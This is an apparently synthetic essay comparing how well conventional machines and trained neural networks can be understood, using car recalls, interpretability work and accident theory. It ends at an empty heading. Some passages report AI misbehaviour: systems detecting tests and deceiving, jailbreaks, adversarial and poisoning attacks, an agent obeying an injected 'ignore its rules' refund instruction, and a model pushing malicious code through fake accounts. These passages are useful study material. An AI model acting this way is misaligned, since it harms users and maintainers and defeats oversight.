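# How well complex machines are understood: conventional engineering, machine learning and the cost of explanation

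## What it means to understand a machine

Opacity is the degree to which a given person cannot find out why a machine does what it does. People use the word mostly for neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on long lists of numbers (weights) that an automatic procedure sets from data. Many lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists think these networks are opaque in a way no earlier technology was. Others reply that nobody fully understands an airliner, a power grid or a large hand-written program either. The question matters for safety law because regulators must decide which machines to approve, and courts must decide who pays when one hurts somebody.

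Acura (2015) recalled about 19,500 cars in the United States because they could brake hard for no reason the driver could see. The emergency braking could come on when a vehicle ahead was travelling near a metal guard rail or fence. The recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-301*, lists the cause as "NR" (not reported), so the public learned when the cars might brake but very little about why.

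Suppose first that people wrote the controller's code by hand, and that an engineer has full access to it. The program divides the distance to the nearest object by the closing speed and applies the brakes when the result falls below 1.5 seconds. The car's log shows an object 24 metres ahead, closing at 20 metres per second, which gives 1.2 seconds. The object was a steel fence on a bend. The engineer can point to the line of code that triggered the brakes, and may even find the memo in which a colleague chose 1.5 seconds as a compromise between braking late and braking unnecessarily.

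Now suppose a trained network takes in the camera images and puts out the braking command. The engineer can replay the recording, get the same command, and then edit the images. If removing a shadow stops the braking, the shadow mattered. The engineer can also print every multiplication between image and command, but there may be millions, and none is labelled "shadow" or "obstacle". There is no memo about any single weight, because no person chose its value.

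Real cars often contain both kinds of program, so a fault may have little to do with the network. Late on a Saturday in October 2021, Tesla sent new software to drivers in an early-access programme, and by the next morning they were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), engineers had reproduced the fault and found its cause by that evening. When a car came out of a standby mode, two of its chips could lose contact with each other. The video networks on one chip then ran irregularly and produced negative velocities for nearby vehicles, and the car braked. The engineers repaired the link between the chips, which they could do without knowing what any weight was for. They were also lucky that the fault had appeared overnight with an update and that they could reproduce it at will.

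### Prediction, mechanism and design reasons

In these stories, "understanding" a machine can mean at least three things. A person may be able to predict what the machine will do. They may know its mechanism, the chain of causes inside it that leads from input to output. They may also know the design reasons, which explain why the makers gave each part its form.

An old wall thermostat shows how someone can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room cools until it closes an electrical contact and the boiler starts. A small magnet sits beside the contact. A tenant who has spent a winter with this thermostat can predict to within a degree when the heating will come on, perhaps without ever having seen the strip. A technician who takes the cover off can follow the whole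 mechanism, including the magnet, and still not know the switching temperature if the dial has lost its markings. The technician may also not know why the magnet is there. The designer added it to snap the contact shut, because a contact that closes slowly makes sparks, which burn the metal away. Someone who had read only the design notes would know the magnet's purpose but could not predict when the boiler will start.

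Medicine is a large-scale example of prediction without an understanding of mechanism. Chesterman (2020) points out in *Through A Glass, Darkly* that regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials even when nobody is sure how the drugs work.

The reverse also happens. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the example of the logistic map, a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

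xₙ₊₁ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the population in generation n, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is the growth rate. With r = 4, a starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.53049 after ten generations, while a starting value of 0.52 leads to 0.99577. The entire mechanism fits on one line, yet a biologist who can measure the population only to the nearest hundredth cannot predict the size of the tenth generation.

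### How people make each kind of machine

Engineers who build a conventional system usually start from a specification, a statement of what the system must do. The specification for the braking controller might require a car travelling at 30 metres per second on a dry road to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle, and might cap false activations per million kilometres. The engineers then divide the machine into parts, such as radar, computer and brake pump, and write requirements for each.

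Engineers work out the requirements for a machine's parts using models, which are usually mathematical descriptions that predict behaviour. A simple model gives a car's stopping distance as d = v² / (2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 metres per second, with μ at 0.7, the car needs about 66 metres to stop. Its radar therefore has to detect a stopped vehicle from further away than that, with an extra margin for delay. Anyone can later check why the radar needs that range by redoing the calculation. Engineers test the parts, and then the whole car, against the specification.

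When a machine's design is well documented, an investigator has the specification, drawings, source code, calculations and test reports, along with records that trace each part back to the requirement behind it. These records sometimes have gaps, and engineering models leave things out.

The makers of a trained network also take decisions, at a different level. Stein and Raidl describe the usual procedure. Researchers first choose an architecture: how many artificial neurons the network has, how they connect, and what each one computes. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The researchers also collect examples with the right answers attached, such as road scenes with the labels "brake" and "do not brake", and they choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels.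 The weights start out as random numbers. After that a program adjusts them, over and over, by the rule

new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

where ε, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. The procedure is called gradient descent, because each step moves the weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

A toy network with one weight, w, illustrates the arithmetic of training. Its output is w times x. One training example has x = 2 and the right answer 6. If w starts at 1, the network outputs 2, and the squared error is (6 − 2)² = 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, the next output is 3.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. Further steps move w towards 3. In a large network, the slope for each weight depends on the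 current values of the other weights, so each step changes the slopes for the next. After training, the researchers test the network on examples they had held out. If it does badly, they change the settings and train again.

This process leaves behind the architecture, the training code, the data, the settings, the finished weights and the test scores. In one respect that is a better record than most factories keep, since anyone who has all of it can repeat the process, apart from rounding differences between computers. But the record can give design reasons only for the decisions people made, not for the values of individual weights. The weight in the toy example moved to 1.8 only because the slope was −16.

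### Where opacity comes from

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity, and a court order can deal with it. Chesterman describes how a Wisconsin judge cited a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treats its algorithm as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it had produced the score.

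People may also fail to understand a machine because they lack expertise. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which much of this literature draws on, calls this technical illiteracy. Courts ordinarily remedy it with expert witnesses.

Even experts can find a system too complex to review in full. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, observe that someone who can follow any single part of a system may be unable to work through all its connections and weights, and that if developers retrain a network every few weeks, a new version may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. Chesterman puts lack of expertise and complexity in one category and recommends experts for both. It seems better to separate them, because hiring an expert supplies the missing knowledge but doesn't reduce the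 amount there is to review.

Learning itself is the disputed source of opacity. Burrell treated the opacity it produces as a separate form, and Chesterman calls it natural opacity. His example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not explain. In the 2020 paper Chesterman described deep learning methods as "impossible to explain in a manner that humans can comprehend", but in his later book chapter, *Opacity* (2021), he wrote "difficult or impossible". The change matters because if explanation is only difficult, natural opacity looks more like a severe case of complexity, which some critics argue enough effort would overcome.

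Wood and Rebera make the stronger claim that large trained networks are opaque in principle, so that no user or developer may be able to understand them. One of their reasons is that the relevant mathematics or natural laws may not be known yet, but this is a limit of present science and also applies to some conventional machines. Another is that training sets part of a network's program without human oversight. This is true, but it describes how the program was made. Someone could still study the finished program, and it takes a further argument to show that they must fail.

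Stein and Raidl distinguish two things a person may not know about a network. Prediction opacity is ignorance of what patterns in the world a trained network has captured. Learning opacity is ignorance of how training unfolded and why it went the way it did. (Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* has an earlier version of the distinction, between inference-opacity and training-opacity.) In the case of the braking car, an engineer might establish that dark bands across the road push the network's output towards braking, without knowing why training led to this. Or the engineer might discover that a contractor had mislabelled a thousand pictures of shadows, and fix the fault by correcting the labels and retraining, without locating it among the weights.

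Full access does not remove learning opacity, and Stein and Raidl trace this to features that training shares with weather and ecosystems. One is feedback between each weight and the rest. Another is sensitivity to the starting point. They cite a 2015 experiment in which a network trained successfully when its initial weights were drawn from one random distribution, but failed to train when a single parameter of that distribution was changed. Training is also sensitive to the data. Koh and Liang found in 2017 that an invisible change to one training image reversed the answers on 16 of 30 test images. Because the change was a deliberate attack, the result is stronger evidence of how sensitive training can be than of how sensitive it usually is.

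Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible. Their examples show that experts often cannot anticipate what training will produce, but they don't show whether experts can explain a result once they have it. Interpretability researchers examine the inner workings of trained networks to try to find out.

### Opaque to whom, and for what

How opaque a machine is depends on who is asking about it, why they are asking, and how much money and time are available to find an answer.

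In its *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin for dealers, Honda blamed "software programming issues" for unexpected slowing in some cars from 2017 to 2020. A mechanic needs no further explanation, because the remedy is a software update, for which Honda allows 0.3 hours of labour. A driver with a whiplash injury would want a much fuller explanation, and there may be such drivers. In an inquiry into unprompted emergency braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be connected to the fault.

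A regulator can also do its job without knowing the cause of a fault. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation, covering about 695,000 Teslas, into sudden slowing under cruise control. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within three seconds, and many reports involved sunny roads with shadows. In the closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), investigators noted that some of the data fitted Tesla's move in 2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but they named no root cause. They closed the case after more than four years because they had identified no collisions, reports had fallen to three in the first half of 2026, and they judged the hazard low. The lack of a named cause does not prove that nobody could have found one.

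People trying to understand the same machine can have very different resources. In 2021, Tesla's engineers had the source code, reports from the fleet, and colleagues who tested the repair through the night. An expert working for one injured driver might need a court order to see the code, and would charge by the hour to read it.

Understanding matters to safety law both before a machine goes into use and after an accident. Beforehand, someone has to judge how the machine will behave in situations that nobody has met yet. They need assurance, the evidence and argument that justify confidence in its safety, which depends mostly on the ability to predict its behavior. After an accident, the inquiry focuses on a single event. In April 2024 a motorcycle ran into the back of a test vehicle in Las Vegas belonging to the robotaxi company Zoox, whose software had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist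 alongside. In the recall it later filed with NHTSA, Zoox wrote that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously", and it fixed the problem with an update. "Over-cautiously" describes what the vehicle did, but a court asked to find a defect, and to decide who must prove it, may also want to know what inside the software led to the braking and whether a safer design was available to its makers.

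## The case that machine learning is opaque in a new way

If a large trained network hurts someone, even its makers may be able to explain little to a court. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work. He thought the alarm was justified and called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

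Amodei compares trained networks with ordinary software, such as a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer put that feature in. When a trained network summarises a financial document, by contrast, nobody can say precisely why it picks one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but nobody plans the internal machinery that results.

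Most people are used to not understanding machines. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott says he doesn't know exactly how a toaster oven works but assumes that someone does. If Amodei is right, no one understands a large trained network that well.

Engineers worried about the opacity of neural networks long before ChatGPT. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Whitby, who wrote in 1996 that software built on neural networks seemed "inscrutable" almost by definition. People could test it on many cases and know that it worked, but would typically never know exactly how. According to Nusser, safety specialists still distrusted even very accurate networks in 2009 because nobody could prove that they would perform well on every possible input.

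In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, similarly concludes that current methods leave many behaviours partly unexplained and are hard to apply to the largest networks. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of networks, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and one of the firm's partners conceded the point when pressed.

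### No design reasons and no modules

People use the metaphor "grown" to make several claims. The simplest is that nobody chose a network's internal parts, so there are no design reasons to recover.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that machine learning is opaque in a new way. On an accompanying web page, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they contrast today's networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained what every number in the program meant, and could have predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed one. The engineers would not have put a gear in the machine, they write, without knowing what it did. Ruby (2026) likewise writes in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* that every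 part of a car is there for a reason, and that the engineer who designed the car could explain all of it, given enough time.

Deep Blue may be better understood than most conventional software. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) cites a joint initiative of several US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, that identified a "software understanding gap". For decades, organisations have spent more on producing software than on understanding it, and many operators of important systems cannot verify what their software does. Still, somebody once had a reason for most lines of hand-written code, even if that person left long ago and wrote nothing down, whereas nobody ever had that kind of reason for a single weight in a trained network.

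People can work out what a part does even if nobody designed it. Physiologists, for example, can explain the heart very well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a network is harder to explain because people understand it at the wrong level. They compare it to a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how a differential works wants to hear about gears, not quantum fields. Researchers know everything about the arithmetic inside a network, but that is like knowing the physics of the differential without having noticed the gears.

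Engineers give a conventional machine a useful middle level of description when they divide it into parts and write requirements for each. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how this works for critical systems such as flight controls. Engineers arrange the components so that safety depends on as few as possible, and they keep those few simple. They can then check that the components' specifications satisfy the requirements for the whole system, and that the finished program satisfies the specifications. They also check that any code that no requirement called for, such as unused functions in a library, can do no unacceptable harm.

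It is hard to see how anyone could carry out these checks inside a trained network. The network in a car may contain something that recognises pedestrians, but nobody wrote a specification for it or defined which parts of the network belong to it. No particular weight is there to meet a requirement, so the check for harmless leftovers would have to cover the whole network. Bengio and colleagues add that networks spread information across their neurons, so it is difficult to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour among billions or trillions of numbers. When Amodei and his colleagues first looked inside language networks, they found that most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

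This claim rests on what researchers have found so far and could turn out to be wrong, since a network might have modules even though nobody specified them. Tools such as sparse autoencoders have since extracted cleaner units from networks' jumbled activity, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons.

### Finding faults and trusting tests

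Without known modules, an engineer who sees a network misbehave doesn't know where to look. In late 2024, many chatbots gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated the mistake in a fairly small language network. The researchers had gathered statistics on which texts most strongly activated each position inside the network, and had trained another AI system to summarise the results in English. When they asked the network the question, some of the most active positions were associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the network gave the right answer.

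Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. That is a little unfair, since no five-line program can hold a conversation, and faults in large hand-written programs can also take months to find. It is fairer to compare what happens after someone finds the fault. An engineer who changes the 1.5-second threshold in a hand-written braking controller can search the code for everything else that uses that number. Nobody has a list of everything that uses the date-related activations, and suppressing them permanently might well spoil the network's answers about dates.

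Engineers can also infer less from a successful test of a trained network than from one of a conventional machine. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will normally hold a 39-tonne one. Bloomfield and Rushby write that developers of trained networks hope good performance on the training examples will carry over to similar ones, but have no strong method to guarantee it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that there is typically no formal theory to rely on. Researchers have made a network change its answer completely by altering images in ways no human would notice, and have designed small stickers that cause networks to misread traffic signs. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found a similar weakness in language models, in which people got round safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

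Ordinary software can also change its behavior abruptly. The hand-written braking controller brakes at 1.49 seconds and does nothing at 1.51. But the engineer can find the exact boundary in the code and test on either side of it. In a trained network, the boundaries run through a space of millions of possible pixel values, and nobody knows where they all lie. Mathematicians can prove for some small networks that no slight change to an input will alter the output, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby, the methods do not yet scale to the object detector of a self-driving car. Even if they did, such a proof would show only that the detector's output was stable, not that it was correct.

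The most capable systems may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Amodei worries in particular about deception, and compares testing for it to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, which might reveal something but is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems now distinguish tests from real use more often. If so, passing tests is weak evidence about what is inside a system.

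Conventional machines can also be programmed to cheat on tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were for emissions tests. But people had written the code that detected those tests, and investigators could look for it. The argument also applies to fewer systems than the others do. It concerns general-purpose systems that can detect clues about their situation, and gives little reason to distrust a network that only turns camera images into braking commands.

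### Why very high confidence needs understanding

Bloomfield, of City St George's in London, and Rushby, of the research institute SRI, argue that for the most dangerous machines, engineers cannot test a network enough to be sure of it. If they could, the network's opacity would not matter much.

Their standard example is the airliner. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of a given type. Those aircraft may make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). If a system has run for n hours in tests without a failure, and the testers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50–50. To support the required rate by testing alone, they would have to run the system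 for about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

Airliners are nevertheless approved, and their record justifies it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers also have evidence from examining the design and how it was carried out. Suppose this makes them 95% confident that the system contains no faults. By a method called conservative Bayesian inference, n hours of testing without a failure then make it likely that another 10n hours will pass without one. In the first year, when only a few aircraft are flying, the engineers might need confidence for 100,000 hours, which takes 10,000 hours of tests. The first year's flying then supports the claim for the second year, and so on, provided that conditions stay much the same.

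Most of the confidence in this calculation comes from the 95%, and there is no way to justify that figure for a trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers cannot feasibly gain the necessary understanding, because they arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment and cannot follow its workings in detail. Although a 2025 revision acknowledged that researchers had begun to link concepts to clusters of neurons, it judged this to be "still some way from the understanding required for assurance", a judgement that could become outdated.

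The argument also depends on how much harm a failure would do. Testing might be enough to establish a failure rate of one in a thousand, but only if the tests reproduce real conditions faithfully. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that self-driving cars, like airliners, need a much lower rate. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. His prediction is a guess about public opinion, but it seems reasonable.

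Bloomfield and Rushby leave room for trained networks in dangerous machines, but they recommend trusting the network as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can understand and verify in the usual way. For example, a trained network might fly a drone while a conventional navigation system monitors the drone's position and takes over if the drone leaves a permitted area. The safety case then rests on the navigation system, so engineers don't need to explain the network.

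Guarding a system is harder when the guard also has to recognise things. To check that a car is not about to hit a pedestrian, it must locate the pedestrian, and that usually takes another trained network. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never worked out where she was heading. The car combined its sensor data particularly poorly, and manufacturers now have better methods, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either. They suggest layers of different networks backed by a crude emergency brake, and admit that the layers may all fail together in a scene that is hard to interpret.

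### How unprecedented is it?

Amodei qualifies his claim in a footnote, where he writes that people understand many systems in principle but not in detail. He lists economies, snowflakes, cellular automata, human evolution and the development of the brain. Most of these are weak objections to the word "unprecedented", because nobody manufactures them. Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a few simple rules, are a stronger objection. A person writes every rule, yet the patterns can be impossible to foresee.

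Medicine supplies harder cases. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, notes that Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, before anyone had discovered viruses, when the leading theory blamed infectious diseases on bad smells. Doctors still prescribe antidepressants whose workings they barely understand. Ruby, who holds that AI is grown, also counts wheat, horses and dogs as technologies, because people shaped them over generations to suit human needs. Farmers did this without knowing about genes.

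So if technology includes breeding and medicine, Amodei's sentence is false as written, but a narrower version holds. A vaccine or a horse works through biology that people did not design, whereas a trained network is a program on a computer, and its makers can read every number in it without knowing what most of the numbers do. Even this has precedents, though they come from related areas of computing. In the 1990s programmers were already struggling to understand programs produced by genetic algorithms, which make random changes to candidate programs and keep the ones that work best.

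Scherer thinks people can live with things they do not understand if they test them thoroughly, as they do with drugs. But he distinguishes between not understanding a machine's parts and not understanding how the parts interact. Many people blame the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 on trading algorithms reacting to one another in ways nobody could have predicted. As far as Scherer knew, though, nobody had suggested that the designers failed to understand their own algorithms, and he thought this made the risk easier to manage.

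## The case that opacity is a matter of degree and effort

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that people who call computer systems incomprehensible black boxes focus on the machinery when they should ask what the systems were designed to do and how well they do it.

Kroll describes two ways of understanding a system, which he names after two ways of defining a set in logic. A logician can define a set by a rule, such as "even numbers between 1 and 9", or by listing its members: 2, 4, 6 and 8. Intensional understanding means knowing what a system's makers wanted, how they designed it and why they rejected the alternatives. Extensional understanding means having measured what the system does with real inputs and what happens to people as a result. Trained networks also have makers, who chose the data and decided what would count as success,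 and an investigator can ask them why.

Measurement can reveal a good deal about a program even when its code is secret. Eric Loomis's lawyer could not see how COMPAS had scored him, but in 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll adds that this disparity follows mathematically when arrest rates differ and the program is designed so that a score means the same risk for everyone. This can be worked out without seeing the code. Suppose that police rearrest 50 out of 100 people in one group and 20 out of 100 in another. In both groups, a program labels 60% of those people high-risk, and 60% of everyone it labels high-risk are rearrested. It then wrongly labels 20 of the other 50 people in the first group (40%), but only 8 of the other 80 in the second (10%).

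An advertising company may be unable to tell why one person saw a particular advert, but it pays for the system because it brings in clicks and money. In Kroll's view, anyone who deploys a system has judged it fit for some purpose and must have reasons, which other people can examine. Sometimes they should reject those reasons. A network that scores loan applicants might favour well-dressed people because they tend to repay, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily exploit the rule.

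Kroll concludes that inscrutability is a choice. A company that trains a network on whatever data it has, without deciding what the network should capture, will get something hard to understand. It could have run experiments, collected better data or used another technology. Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice", as in medicine. For him, a mistake counts as malpractice only if more responsible behaviour would have prevented it, and he admits that almost nobody has worked out what responsible behaviour would be.

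Burrell argued that complexity can make a system inscrutable. Kroll answers in a footnote that this, too, is a choice, since many complex systems, such as those in aviation, come with robust safety guarantees. Complexity does not rule out assurance, but as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, aircraft engineers achieve it by keeping critical parts simple and checking them against specifications. Nobody knows how to do this inside a trained network. The sociologist John Downer doubts that even aircraft engineers know enough, because some crashes happen when a well-founded engineering belief turns out to be false.

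### Machines that nobody fully understands

Kroll argues that people can understand both trained networks and other machines. Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, also treats the two alike, but he argues in his 2016 book *Overcomplicated* that nobody fully understands most modern technology. An extract, The Daily Beast's *Tech's Not Our God. Or Our Devil* (2016), begins on 8 July 2015, when United Airlines grounded its planes, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website went down. People suspected a cyberattack, but Arbesman thinks the more likely cause was buggy software that no one fully understood.

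Initial confusion about a failure is weak evidence that a machine is beyond understanding. The false braking of 2021 surprised Tesla's engineers too, but they had found its cause by that evening. Arbesman gives a better example from the writer Thomas Homer-Dixon, who visited a particle accelerator in Strasbourg in 1977 and asked whether anyone understood the whole machine. A scientist told him that "no one understands this machine completely". Even so, each part may have had someone who understood it.

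In an interview that Low (2016) reposted, Arbesman complained that people treat understanding as all or nothing. He thinks they should study complicated technology the way biologists study living things, bit by bit and without expecting to finish. Philosophers worried about opacity before deep learning became common. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for computer simulations, and others later extended it to neural networks. A writer in Eurozine mocks a 2016 headline, "Deep learning is creating computer systems we don't fully understand", for implying that people had fully understood their computers until then.

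Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, explains how engineers can fail to understand their own machine even when they can inspect all of its software. Engineers build a self-driving car in layers, with the driving software running on an operating system, which runs on processors installed in the car. Different people work on each layer and assume that the layers below it work. A mathematical proof that the driving software stays within certain limits therefore holds only while the hardware works properly.

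Heat is one way the layers affect each other. Processors slow down when they get hot. Designers can guarantee a minimum speed, but they usually let the computer do extra calculations when it is cool, so the same car might recognise the same object slightly better on a cold day. Héder also imagines two cars that are identical except that one is bright yellow and the other pale grey. The grey one has more accidents because pedestrians don't notice it, although the software's design doesn't cover paint colour.

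The heat and the paint have nothing to do with weights learned from data. Héder's examples are good evidence that opacity has other sources, but he does not claim that other software is as opaque as networks. He thinks the opacity of networks would by itself do much to show that designers cannot settle a car's behaviour in advance, and that problems like heat and paint add to the difficulty.

### Accidents that nobody could foresee

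The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued that some of this ignorance is unavoidable. His theory grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) attributes the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

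Perrow classifies systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. But a chemical plant may use waste heat from one step to warm an earlier one, so a failure in either step can affect the other. Tight coupling means a lack of slack. Steps follow one another in a fixed order, and operators cannot pause the process or easily replace what has broken.

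A dam is tightly coupled but not complex. If part of it gives way, people may be unable to stop the collapse, but they can understand it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody else can take the class when a lecturer is ill. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody understands at the time and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow calls the result a normal accident, because it is inherent in the system even if it is very rare.

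Designers cannot think through every combination of failures, because there are too many. If a plant has 1,000 parts and each can fail in one way, there are 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 possible pairs and about 41 billion possible sets of four.

Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than people might expect. He writes that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were not normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. He acknowledges that commercial flying has become safer than being at home, even though he counts aircraft among complex, tightly coupled systems.

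The theory is also mainly about prediction. Nobody foresaw how the four failures at Three Mile Island would interact, but people could explain it afterwards. That doesn't settle whether anyone can explain a fault inside a trained network. Perrow also didn't think that unforeseeable accidents excused anybody. He wanted society to redesign the most dangerous systems, scale them back or abandon them, so saying that a trained network is no more mysterious than a nuclear reactor offers little reassurance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies his ideas to AI, criticises developers who equate better performance with safety.

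### Recording, repeating and altering

Trained networks are easier to investigate than most machines in one important respect, because researchers can rerun them on the same input with one part changed. After an air crash, investigators have the wreckage and whatever measurements the flight recorder kept, but they cannot send the same aircraft through the same storm again to test the effect of a single part.

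In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who described AI systems as "grown", lists the advantages that researchers studying neural networks have over brain scientists. The network researchers can read every weight, record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, and go back for more if they forgot something. They can also switch neurons off, which in one experiment removed trees from the pictures that a network generated. Because they can all study exactly the same network, specialists in InceptionV1, an image network, know that the neuron labelled 4c:447 detects cars.

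*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program for finding where an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, went wrong. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message with an instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the customer's order, decides to give a refund, issues it and sends a courteous message. The program reruns the agent many times from each step and counts how often the outcome is still bad. Rerunning from an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later decision, so an early step can appear to be the cause when it is not. The program therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, here the decision to refund. A developer then knows which step to fix, but not what inside the network produced the decision.

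Investigators can repeat a run exactly only if the network does the same thing twice. Kroll wrote in 2018 that people can build any computer system to be fully reproducible, and that failing to do so when reproducibility matters is malpractice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large language model given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 words or word fragments. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight as "New York City".

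The differences came from rounding. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, so the order of the additions matters. Servers process requests in batches, and the order can change with batch size. When the researchers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller network, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of 26. Another team later reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Researchers can also repeat training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) replayed 2,100 steps of further training on networks with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit. Kroll was right that reproducibility is a choice, though it takes more computing time.

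An investigator may have perfect records and still not have an explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular neuroscience methods to the processor of an early Atari games console. Their simulation gave the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the processor ran three games. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found that 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 1,565 for none. Each transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add numbers, and none is specialised for a game. But removing some of them stopped only one game, so a naive investigator might have concluded that a transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong*. Engineering students understand this chip well because they learn about its adders and registers, but Jonas and Kording could not recover that description from the data.

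Jonas and Kording's experiment supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that people need to find the right level of description. It leaves open whether anyone can find one for a trained network, since other methods might work better. Jonas and Kording thought removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

In July 2026, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran simulated versions of the test and found that the system often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it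 said an attack would harm real people.

This evidence is better than air crash investigators usually get, but it did not settle why newer systems behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the systems detecting that they were being tested.

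### Where the two sides really disagree

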